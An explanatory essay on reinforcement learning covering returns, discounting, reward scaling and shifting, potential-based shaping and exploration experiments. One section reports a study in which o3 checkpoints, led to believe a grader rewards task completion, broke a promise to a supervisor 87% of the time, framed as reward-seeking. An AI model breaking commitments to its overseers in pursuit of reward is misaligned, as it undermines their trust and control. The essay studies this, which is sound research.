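# Maximising expected return in reinforcement learning, and why the scale and sign of rewards matter

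## Expected return, and what happens when rewards are scaled, shifted or negated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that maximise its total numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train game players and robot controllers, and AI companies now use it to train the large language models behind chatbots. The learner is called the agent, and everything outside its direct control is its environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) count a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, along with the computation of the reward, because the agent cannot change any of them at will.

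The agent and environment interact in steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. A negative reward is a penalty. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. A decision problem with this property is called a Markov decision process.

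Sutton and Barto give the example of an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The designer expresses how bad a flat battery is only through that −3. If the reward were −0.3 instead, searching on a low battery would be much more worthwhile.

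A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. To compare policies one needs a measure of success that looks past the next reward, since an action also affects which states, and so which rewards, come later. That measure is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

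The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Discounting also keeps the return finite. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite undiscounted return, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ its return is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

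Tasks that end, such as a game of chess, are called episodic, and if every episode is sure to end, $\gamma$ can be exactly 1. Tasks with no natural last step, such as running a chemical plant, are called continuing. Sutton and Barto cover both with one formula by treating the end of an episode as entry into a special state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is zero. That zero determines when adding a constant to the rewards is harmless.

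The objective is the expected return from the start,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_{t+1}\right],$$

where the expectation averages over chance in the environment and over the agent's own random choices. An optimal policy is one for which $J$ is as high as it can be. Because $J$ is an average, a certain 5 and a coin flip between 0 and 10 are worth the same.

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes, with no discounting, and the episode ends when it completes either one. Route A takes 2 steps and gives a total reward of 5. Route B takes 10 steps and gives a total reward of 8. B is optimal because its return is higher, and its extra length does not reduce that return. Length would matter under discounting. If each route gave all its reward on the last step and $\gamma$ were 0.9, the return would be 4.5 for A and about 3.1 for B, so A would be optimal.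 The discount factor is therefore part of the definition of the task, just as the rewards are.

### Two ways to learn

Most algorithms estimate value functions. The value of a state, $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return from $s$ under the policy $\pi$. The value of an action, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Since a return is one reward plus the discounted return that follows, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an agent learn from single steps without waiting for the end of an episode.

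Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, gives separate chapters to value-based and policy-based methods. Q-learning is the best-known value-based method. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much return the agent can get by taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on, and after every step it corrects one estimate:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\Big[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\Big].$$

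The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the fraction of this error that is added to the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the highest estimate in the next state is 5, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The new target is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, so the error is 1.5, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 4.15. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

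Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, for instance the weights of a neural network. After an action, the simplest version of the method changes them by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t).$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)$ makes the action just taken more probable. The update multiplies this gradient by $G_t - b$, which scales the step and reverses its direction when negative. The baseline $b$ is a reference level, such as the average return so far, and $G_t - b$ estimates the advantage, the amount by which the action did better than that reference.

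The two routes show what a baseline does. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, chooses B with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and starts at $\theta = 0$, where both routes are equally likely. With $\alpha = 1$ and no baseline, a trip along B raises $\theta$ by 4, and a trip along A lowers it by 2.5, because A also brought a positive return and so also becomes more probable. The average update is +0.75, towards B. With a baseline of 6.5, halfway between the two returns, a trip along either route raises $\theta$ by 0.75, so the average update is unchanged but no longer varies from trip to trip. In general, a baseline that does not depend on the action taken leaves the average update unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero.

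### Multiplying, adding and changing the sign

Multiply every reward by a positive number $k$. Each return is a weighted sum of rewards, so each return gets multiplied by $k$, and so does the average:

$$J_{\text{scaled}}(\pi) = k\,J(\pi).$$

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $k$ doesn't change which of two policies has the higher expected return. This holds with or without discounting, and whether or not the task can end. With $k = 10$, the two routes have returns of 50 and 80, so B is still better.

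Addition is harder. In a continuing task, a reward shift of $c$ contributes $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \cdots$ to every return, which comes to

$$\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The amount is the same for every policy and every state, so it doesn't affect how they compare. Sutton and Barto set this as an exercise, asking whether the signs of the rewards are important "or only the intervals between them". Their task is a grid of 25 squares in which one special square gives a reward of 10, another gives 5, walking into the outer wall gives −1, and all other moves give 0. Under a policy that moves at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the best square has a value of 8.8 and the worst −2.0. If 1 is added to every reward, hitting the wall gives 0 and an ordinary move gives 1. Every value rises by 10, to 18.8 for the best square and 8.0 for the worst. The squares keep their order, and only the intervals between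 rewards matter in this task.

The next exercise in Sutton and Barto poses the same question for an episodic task, and there the answer changes. If $T$ steps remain, the shift contributes only

$$c + \gamma c + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma},$$

which becomes simply $cT$ when $\gamma = 1$. The agent collects $c$ while the episode lasts and zero afterwards, so the contribution depends on $T$, and $T$ usually depends on the policy. For an undiscounted task the objective becomes

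$$J_{\text{shifted}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T].$$

A positive shift rewards the agent for each extra step in an episode, and a negative shift penalises it. The extra term cancels out of comparisons between policies only if all policies produce episodes of the same length, such as when every episode ends after exactly 100 steps.

Subtracting $d$ from each step's reward gives route A a return of $5 - 2d$ and route B a return of $8 - 10d$. The returns are equal when $d = 3/8$, and A is the better route when $d$ is larger.

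| Change to the rewards | Route A (2 steps) | Route B (10 steps) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | B |
| Multiply by 10 | 50 | 80 | B |
| Subtract 1/4 per step | 4.5 | 5.5 | B |
| Subtract 3/8 per step | 4.25 | 4.25 | Tie |
| Subtract 1/2 per step | 4 | 3 | A |
| Add 1 per step | 7 | 18 | B |
| Reverse every sign | −5 | −8 | A |

The threshold of 3/8 scales with the rewards. If a designer first multiplies the rewards by 10, the penalty must exceed 3.75 per step for A to have the higher expected return. Rescaling one part of the reward but not the per-step penalty changes the task.

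Adding 1 per step leaves B ahead of A only because B, the better route, is also the longer one. A third option, C, wanders for 100 steps and receives no reward, so it is originally the worst of the three. Adding just 0.1 per step makes A worth 5.2, B worth 9 and C worth 10. Subtracting a constant carries the opposite danger. In pole-balancing, another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright and receives 1 for every step until the pole falls. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes all policies tie at zero, so the agent has nothing to learn. Subtracting 2 makes it optimal to drop the pole as fast as possible, and the same arithmetic explains why some agents end tasks early in practice.

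Penalties can specify a task correctly, just as positive rewards can. Sutton and Barto also describe pole-balancing as a continuing task with discounting, in which the reward is −1 at each failure and 0 otherwise. The agent never receives a positive reward, so the best it can do is keep the pole up to delay the next −1 for as long as possible.

Reversing the sign of every reward gives $J_{\text{negated}}(\pi) = -J(\pi)$. This reverses the ranking of policies, so the policy with the lowest expected return under the original rewards becomes optimal. Of the two routes, A is now better, with −5 against −8. If C is available, it is the best, with 0. An agent that learns from negated rewards is quite unlike one that has learned nothing, because a good algorithm will find the worst behaviour as efficiently as it would otherwise have found the best.

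### Which changes are always safe

Designers often want to change rewards by more than a constant, because an agent that is rewarded only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find the reward by chance. Adding rewards for progress, known as reward shaping, can speed up learning, but it can also lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal and not penalised for moving away.

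Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can never do this. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state, and for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. In the discounted sum of the extra rewards along any path, the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from one step cancels the $-\Phi(s')$ from the next. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, as long as the potential at the end of an episode is zero. (If the task never ends, discounting makes the last term approach zero.) The policy cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. In the undiscounted bicycle example, riding in a full circle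 now earns no extra reward, because the agent loses as much by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding closer.

The theorem also shows that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying the original reward by a positive number. Any other addition makes a bad policy optimal in some environment. This part of the theorem assumes that the environment's dynamics could be anything. The course notes *Reward Shaping* mention a later version, by Jenner and colleagues in 2022, that needs weaker assumptions.

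The constant shift fits into this scheme. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and every state has the same potential, $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$, the formula gives exactly $c$ for every step of a continuing task. In an episodic task the potential at the end must be zero, so the formula gives $c$ for every step except the last, which gets $c/(1-\gamma)$. This final amount is the last step's $c$ plus the discounted sum of every later $c$ that the agent misses because the episode ends. A designer can therefore shift the rewards of an episodic task without changing the best policy, but must add $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$ at the last step.

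Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, came to the same question from the other side. They study programs that infer a reward function from human demonstrations or comparisons, where many different reward functions fit the data equally well, and they ask when the ambiguity matters. Their answer extends the 1999 theorem by describing, for one given task, the full set of changes that preserve its optimal policies. That set is larger. Raise the pay of route A from 5 to 7 and leave B alone: the change is neither a rescaling nor potential-based, and B is still optimal. More generally, a new reward function $R'$ keeps the same optimal actions in a task if one can assign a number $\Psi(s)$ to every state so that

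$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Here $\Psi$ plays the part of the optimal value function under the new rewards. The catch is that to check this condition one has to know how the environment works, and most people who use reinforcement learning do so because they don't.

Skalse and colleagues also consider objectives other than plain expected return, and for some of these, scaling the rewards can change which policy is best. One common variant adds a bonus, weighted by $\tau$, for choosing actions randomly. For a single choice between the two routes, the best policy then picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{return}/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, the agent takes B about 95% of the time. If the rewards are divided by 10, it takes B only 57% of the time, and if they are multiplied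 by 10, it takes B practically always. This happens because scaling the rewards doesn't scale the bonus, so their relative weight changes. Scaling has the same effect when the objective contains any other fixed term, such as the KL penalty that developers of language models use to keep a policy near a reference model.

### Goals, rewards and what a trained policy pursues

All of this assumes that a designer's goal can be expressed as a reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which this holds. It starts from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Four of the conditions are the classical axioms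 of expected utility: any two lotteries can be compared, preferences do not run in circles, mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison leaves the preference unchanged, and any option ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. The fifth is that putting the same step in front of two histories must shrink the difference in their worth by a discount that depends only on that step. The preferences can be represented by such a discount and a reward that depends only on the latest step if and only if all five conditions hold. People who care about avoiding a bad worst case will often violate the mixing axiom, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel and colleagues, 2021) found tasks that no reward of this kind can express. Where the reward does exist, it is unique up to a positive scale factor. As in episodic tasks, a constant cannot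 be freely added, because the preferences range over histories of different lengths.

An agent trained on a reward may also not end up pursuing it. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that in general it does not, at least with policy-gradient methods that use no model of the environment. In the update, the reward multiplies a change to the parameters, strengthening whatever computation led to the action. If a robot receives a reward for binning rubbish, the update strengthens the computations for recognising and picking up rubbish. Nothing in the formula requires the robot to represent the reward, let alone to prefer it to clean floors. This seems right as a point about the mathematics, and the best reply is empirical.

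The mathematical point holds, and the best reply to Turner is empirical. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on invented documents about which behaviour is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. So training can make a policy more sensitive to beliefs about what earns reward. Turner has since granted that language models, unlike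 the agents in the 2022 essay, already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. The experiment does not settle whether the model values reward for its own sake, since a model that seeks reward for some further purpose would behave the same way.

### The optimal policy and the policy an algorithm reaches

The derivations about scale, shift and sign show which policy is optimal, but not which policy a real algorithm reaches with a given learning rate and a limited number of trials. Abel and colleagues list the effect of reward on learning dynamics among the directions their analysis leaves open.

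Scaling the rewards sometimes leaves a learning agent's behaviour unchanged. Suppose tabular Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, and every reward is multiplied by 10. Given the same experience, every temporal-difference error and every estimate is exactly ten times as large at each step. The same action therefore has the highest estimate in each state, and the agent behaves identically.

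A shift breaks this agreement even in a continuing task, where it cannot affect the optimal policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates to its estimates as one without shaping whose estimates start higher by $\Phi(s)$. The two also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between estimates. Since a constant shift of $c$ corresponds to a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$, adding 1 to every reward at $\gamma = 0.9$ has the same effect as starting every estimate 10 lower. With such pessimistic initial estimates, the first action the agent tries looks better than the untried ones, so the agent tends to repeat it. Subtracting 1 makes the initial estimates optimistic, so the actions the agent tries keep falling short of their estimates and it moves on to the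 others. With neural networks in place of tables, a large shift can also cause numerical problems.

With a policy gradient, the scale of the rewards alone can determine what the agent learns. In the earlier example, the one-parameter policy starts at $\theta = 0$, with $\alpha = 1$ and no baseline. If the agent tries route A first, the update moves $\theta$ to −2.5. The agent will still choose B about one time in 13, often enough to discover that B gives a higher reward. If the rewards are multiplied by 10, the same first trip moves $\theta$ to −25. B is still optimal, but the agent will now choose it only about once in 72 billion attempts.

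## Finding a goal in a maze: a reward on arrival or a penalty for every step

Suppose a designer wants an agent to learn the shortest way through a maze. The designer can express this in rewards in two obvious ways, which Koenig (1997) names in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*. In the goal-reward representation, the agent receives 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. In the action-penalty representation, it receives −1 for every move, including the last. The episode ends at the goal in both.

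Both make the shortest route the best one, although the goal-reward version needs discounting to do so. Without it, every route that reaches the goal has a return of 1, whether it takes three moves or three thousand. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a route of $d$ moves has a return of $\gamma^{d-1}$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. The action-penalty version works either way, and without discounting its return is simply $-d$. If both versions use the same $\gamma$ below 1, their returns are the same quantity on two different scales:

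$$-(1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{d-1}) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{d-1} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the step-penalty return is 9 times the goal-reward return, minus 10. A route of three moves has a return of 0.81 with the goal reward and −2.71 with the step penalty.

Discounting can change the best route in a maze with traps. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, consider robots that can fall down a staircase and never get out. Suppose a safe route takes 20 moves, while a shortcut takes 5 but has an even chance of ending in a trap. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the goal-reward return is 0.135 for the safe route and 0.328 for the shortcut, so the shortcut is optimal, as it is under the discounted action penalty. Without discounting, a trapped agent receives −1 on every step forever under the action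 penalty, so the safe route is better. At any given $\gamma$ below 1, however, the two reward schemes still favour the same route. They differ in how long an agent takes to find the goal in the first place.

### From exponential to cubic

In 1991 Steven Whitehead proved that the number of moves Q-learning needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states in the maze, although experimenters were reporting that it did well on such tasks. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the problem came from how the task was set up, and that a small change to the rewards or the starting estimates avoids the exponential growth. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), their longer paper, gives tight bounds. With a penalty of 1 per action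 and estimates that start at zero, the number of moves grows at most with the cube of the number of states.

These proofs use a simple version of Q-learning that always takes the action with the highest estimated value and keeps no map. The agent can get from any state to any other. Because its moves have deterministic outcomes, the learning rate can be 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state.

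The difference is visible even in a corridor of four squares, where the agent starts on square 1 and the goal is square 4. From squares 2 and 3 it can go left or right, and from square 1 only right. Under the goal-reward representation, the first move brings a reward of 0 and leads to a square where the best estimate is 0, so the estimate for that move stays at 0. The same happens on every move until the agent reaches the goal. All actions stay tied, so the agent picks among them at random, with no record of which ones it has already tried. This random walk takes 9 moves on average to reach square 4.

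Under the action-penalty representation, the estimates change from the first move. The table shows this, without discounting, for an unlucky agent that goes left whenever two estimates are tied.

| Move | From → to | Estimate that changes | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | Right from 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | Left from 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 3 | 1 → 2 | Right from 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 4 | 2 → 3 | Right from 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
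| 5 | 3 → 2 | Left from 3 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 6 | 2 → 3 | Right from 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 7 | 3 → 4 | Right from 3 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

On move 2 the agent goes the wrong way, and the estimate for going left falls to −2. When it comes back to square 2, going right is untried and still has an estimate of 0, so the agent goes right. The same thing happens on square 3. The agent takes at most seven moves to reach the goal, and averages 5.5 if it breaks ties at random.

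The five final estimates add up to −7, which is −1 for each move. The sum equals minus the number of moves in any maze, and this is why the bound is cubic. Each move replaces an estimate that was the best at the agent's current state with −1 plus the best estimate at the next state. The sum of all estimates minus the best estimate at the agent's current state therefore falls by exactly 1 per move. No estimate ever drops below minus the true number of moves to the goal, which is at most $n$ in a maze of $n$ states. With at most one action from each state to each other state, there are fewer than $n^2$ estimates, so the agent must reach the goal within $n^3$ moves.

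A random walk crosses a plain corridor in an average time that grows only with the square of its length, but it can be much slower in other mazes. One example is a row of 22 squares with the start at one end and the goal at the other. On each of the 20 squares in between, one action leads forward and the other sends the agent back to the start. A random walker needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about 3.1 million moves on average. Adding up how far each of the penalised agent's estimates can fall shows that it needs at most 671 moves, even if every tie goes against it.

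Cubic growth can still mean many moves, but no learner that starts without knowledge of the maze can guarantee slower growth across all mazes. Koenig and Simmons prove this in *Exploration with and without a Map*, using a maze in which an unlucky agent tries every action that leads away from the goal before the one that leads towards it. Keeping a map still helps in some mazes. In another of their examples, with 101 states, the map-free Q-learner can need 62,475 moves, while a learner that explores in the same order but takes the shortest known path to each untried action needs at most 3,974.

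### Optimistic starting values

The penalty works because an initial estimate of 0 is too high when every move gives a reward of $-1$. Starting the estimates too high has the same effect with the goal-reward representation. Suppose they all start at 1, the largest return possible, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Trying an action that doesn't reach the goal lowers its estimate to at most $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, so the agent then prefers an action it hasn't tried. Koenig proves that this version also needs at most cubically many moves.

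This is called optimistic initialisation. A starting estimate is optimistic if it is at least as high as the best return the agent could get by taking that action.

Penalising every step is equivalent to rewarding arrival and starting with optimistic values. Under the conversion between the two scales, an action-penalty estimate of 0 corresponds to a goal-reward estimate of $1/\gamma$, or 10/9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A Q-learner with action penalties and zero starting values therefore makes the same choices as one with goal rewards and starting values of $1/\gamma$, provided they break ties the same way.

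Optimism is less reliable where actions have uncertain outcomes. A few unlucky results can push the estimate for a good action below its true value, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try that one again. Koenig borrows the term "sticking" for this. The learning rate also has to be below 1 in such tasks so that the estimate averages over outcomes, which makes a high starting value wear off more slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 12% of the starting value remains in an estimate after 20 updates.

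### Shifting rewards as a way to set starting values

Wiewiora's equivalence implies that a designer can also get optimistic starting values by shifting the rewards. In a continuing task at $\gamma = 0.99$, subtracting 1 from every reward is like starting every estimate 100 higher.

This is useful with neural networks, which have no table of estimates to fill in. A new network usually outputs values near zero, and a shift moves the true values up or down relative to those outputs. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) extend the equivalence to this setting in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. As in a table, a negative shift makes the agent explore and a positive one makes it stick to what it has already learned about. The equivalence is looser with a network, because an update for one state also changes the output for others.

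The first test was a grid maze with the start in one corner, the goal in the opposite corner and a reward of 1 only at the goal. Tabular Q-learning found the goal sooner with a negative shift, which subtracts a constant from every reward, than with random exploration or a bonus for rarely visited states. On five tasks where the goal is hard to find, subtracting 0.5 from every reward also improved exploration by deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network in place of the table.

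More surprisingly, random network distillation, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar states, made the DQN perform worse than it did with no bonus. Every state is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the bonus amounts to a positive shift in reward, which makes a Q-learner explore less. The bonus also cannot help the agent reach a state for the first time, because the agent collects it only after arriving. When Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant large enough to keep the bonus from ever being positive, the method beat the plain DQN.

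Caution can also help, particularly in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. If it overrates an action missing from the records, it cannot try the action and correct the error. Sun and colleagues added positive and negative shifts to two standard offline methods. Over ten runs per setting, the positive shifts improved performance and the negative ones reduced it. For simulated robots that learn by acting, they trained three value networks on the same experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random for each policy update. In all five environments, this method outperformed the standard algorithm it was built on.

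Positive and negative shifts have opposite effects, which is good evidence for the theory, but there is no theory yet of how large the shift should be. Many of these tasks can end, and in those a shift also changes the return from a long episode, unless the designer corrects the last reward. In a maze whose only exit is the goal, a negative shift does no harm because it only adds to the agent's incentive to reach the goal quickly.

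### OneMax and MountainCar

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, compared positive and negative reward shifts of several sizes. Their agent controls a genetic algorithm that searches for a hidden string of $n$ bits by mutating and recombining candidate strings. In this problem, called OneMax, a candidate's score is the number of bits it has right. At each iteration the agent sees the best score so far and chooses a number $\lambda$, which sets how many candidates to produce. Its reward is the improvement in score minus the number of candidates evaluated, about $2\lambda$. Theorists have worked out a good formula for $\lambda$, which the agent's choices can be compared against.

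They trained a double DQN, a more stable variant of the DQN, ten times for each problem size, with 500,000 steps per run and $\gamma = 0.99$. With the original rewards, it tended to get stuck on $\lambda = 1$, which uses few evaluations per iteration but is slow overall. The table gives the average number of evaluations per bit for the best policies it found, so lower is better.

| Added to every reward | $n=50$ | $n=100$ | $n=200$ | $n=300$ |
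|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 5.65 | 6.79 | 7.89 | 8.55 |
| +3 | 5.66 | 6.81 | 7.89 | 8.61 |
| +1 | 5.66 | 6.81 | 7.89 | 8.60 |
| 0 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| −1 | 4.99 | 5.68 | 6.58 | 7.04 |
| −3 | 5.05 | 5.42 | 5.98 | 6.48 |
| −5 | 5.00 | 5.52 | 5.67 | 6.12 |
| Theorists' formula | 5.45 | 5.83 | 6.17 | 6.28 |
| Near-optimal policy | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |

At every size, every positive shift did worse than every negative one, and a shift of −5 did better than the theorists' formula. Raising the share of random actions instead, from 20% to as much as 50%, barely helped at $n = 100$.

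Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, and they found that the policy changed much more during training with a shift of −3 than without one. But exploration may not fully explain the gain.

An episode ends when the genetic algorithm solves the puzzle, so shifting the rewards also changes the task. An iteration with $\lambda = 8$ is penalised for about 16 evaluations and one with $\lambda = 1$ for at most 2. Subtracting 5 from both rewards raises the penalties to about 21 and at most 7, which makes small values of $\lambda$ less advantageous. Adding 3 instead gives an iteration with $\lambda = 1$ a positive reward even if it achieves nothing. Both effects push the results in the direction shown in the table, and the experiment can't separate them.

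The discount factor also mattered. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than about 100 steps away count for little, and a good policy needs around 150 steps at $n = 100$. With $\gamma = 1$ and no shift, the agent reached 6.03 evaluations per bit at $n = 300$, slightly better than the 6.12 it got with a shift of −5. So the negative shift was partly compensating for the discounting of distant rewards, which setting $\gamma = 1$ removes.

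More indirect evidence comes from MountainCar, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) deepened the valley to make the goal harder to find. They trained DQNs with rewards of either 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, or −1 per step and 0 at the goal. They mainly wanted to know whether it helps to send the car back to its starting point at random moments during training, and they ran 2,048 copies for each reset rate.

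With the goal reward, moderate resetting helped considerably, because it cut short long, fruitless trips into the valley and the car reached the goal more often. With the step penalty, resetting made little difference, and the highest resetting rates did some harm, as we would expect if the penalty was already enough for the car to find the goal. These results don't directly compare the two reward schemes, though, since Zhou and colleagues tuned the learning rate and exploration separately for each and report no figures comparing their speeds.

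### When a penalty stops exploration

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, found a case where a very small penalty stopped exploration altogether, although penalties have so far looked like a good way to make an agent explore.

MysteryPath is a grid with a visible goal and an invisible path that leads to it. If the agent steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and each new episode has a new path. To do well, the agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember what it has learned. In the basic version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In the penalty version, it also receives a reward of −1/128 for each step off the path.

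Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six kinds of neural network, five of them with some form of memory, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. Each had ten runs of 20 million steps. With the basic reward, the five networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. With the penalty, all six succeeded in 0%. The agents stopped falling but wandered around safe squares until time ran out. They never received the reward at the goal, so they could not learn to reach it.

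Malegaonkar and colleagues say the penalty for falling leaves the optimum unchanged because falls are avoidable. Strictly, an agent can avoid every fall only if it already knows the path or guesses it. Their conclusion still holds, though, because the penalty is small. With an exploration bonus, one of the better networks fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 7/128, or about 0.05, and reached the goal more than half the time. Its average return was therefore far higher than the zero it would get for staying safe.

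A beginner isn't that good. If an attempt incurs the penalty for seven falls, it has a higher expected return than staying on safe squares only when the chance of success is above about 5%. Below that, staying on safe squares is the better choice for an agent with its present skill, and the policy gradient moves it towards doing so. Once the agent stops exploring, its skill can't improve.

Two kinds of exploration bonus ended the freeze. E3B rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode, and NovelD rewards first visits to unfamiliar places. The two networks that had gained most from the bonuses under the basic reward recovered to between 55% and 59%, close to what they achieved with a bonus and no penalty. The network without memory stayed at or near zero because it couldn't remember any path it found.

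E3B and NovelD worked about equally well, although E3B's bonus was about 2.6 times the penalty per step and NovelD's only 0.3 times, so their success didn't depend on outweighing the penalty. It seems to be enough that the agent keeps moving until it happens to reach the goal, which it did within the first 10,000 steps in the runs with recorded times. This is consistent with the finding that a positive bonus hurts a DQN, because PPO samples actions from its policy and subtracts a baseline. A bonus that is the same everywhere therefore largely cancels out, leaving differences that favour unfamiliar states.

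### Costs the agent can and cannot avoid

Whether a penalty drives an agent onwards or makes it stay still depends on what triggers the penalty. In the maze, every action gives a reward of −1, and the agent can only stop these penalties by reaching the goal. In MysteryPath, the agent receives a penalty only when it falls, so it can avoid penalties entirely by staying on safe squares.

In the four-square corridor, letting the agent wait without a penalty can stop it from ever reaching the goal. Suppose each move still carries a penalty of 1, reaching square 4 adds 10, and waiting gives a reward of 0. The best policy is still to walk straight to the goal, for a return of 7. But if the agent starts with all estimates at zero, goes right, and then happens to go left, its estimate for going right from square 1 is now −1, while its estimate for waiting there is still 0. The agent therefore waits,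 receives 0, and goes on waiting forever. If waiting also carried a penalty of 1, its estimate would fall each time the agent chose it, and the agent would soon move again.

That remedy might not work in MysteryPath. Every failed episode there lasts 128 steps, so a fixed penalty per step would lower the return of a cautious agent and one that keeps falling by the same amount, and falling would still be worse. A fixed penalty also relies on the goal being the only way to end the episode.

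An agent that can wait without penalty doesn't always freeze, either. Malegaonkar and colleagues put a similar penalty on movement in a second task, in which the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. Performance didn't collapse. They attribute this to the lack of a penalty-free state to settle in, but their appendix describes an action in that task that carries no penalty. A more likely reason is that the reward is easy to find. An agent that ignores the first object and guesses still gets a reward of 1 half the time, so even early in training it does better by walking to the end than by standing still.

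## A simulated wolf and a robot arm: agents that end a task early or never finish it

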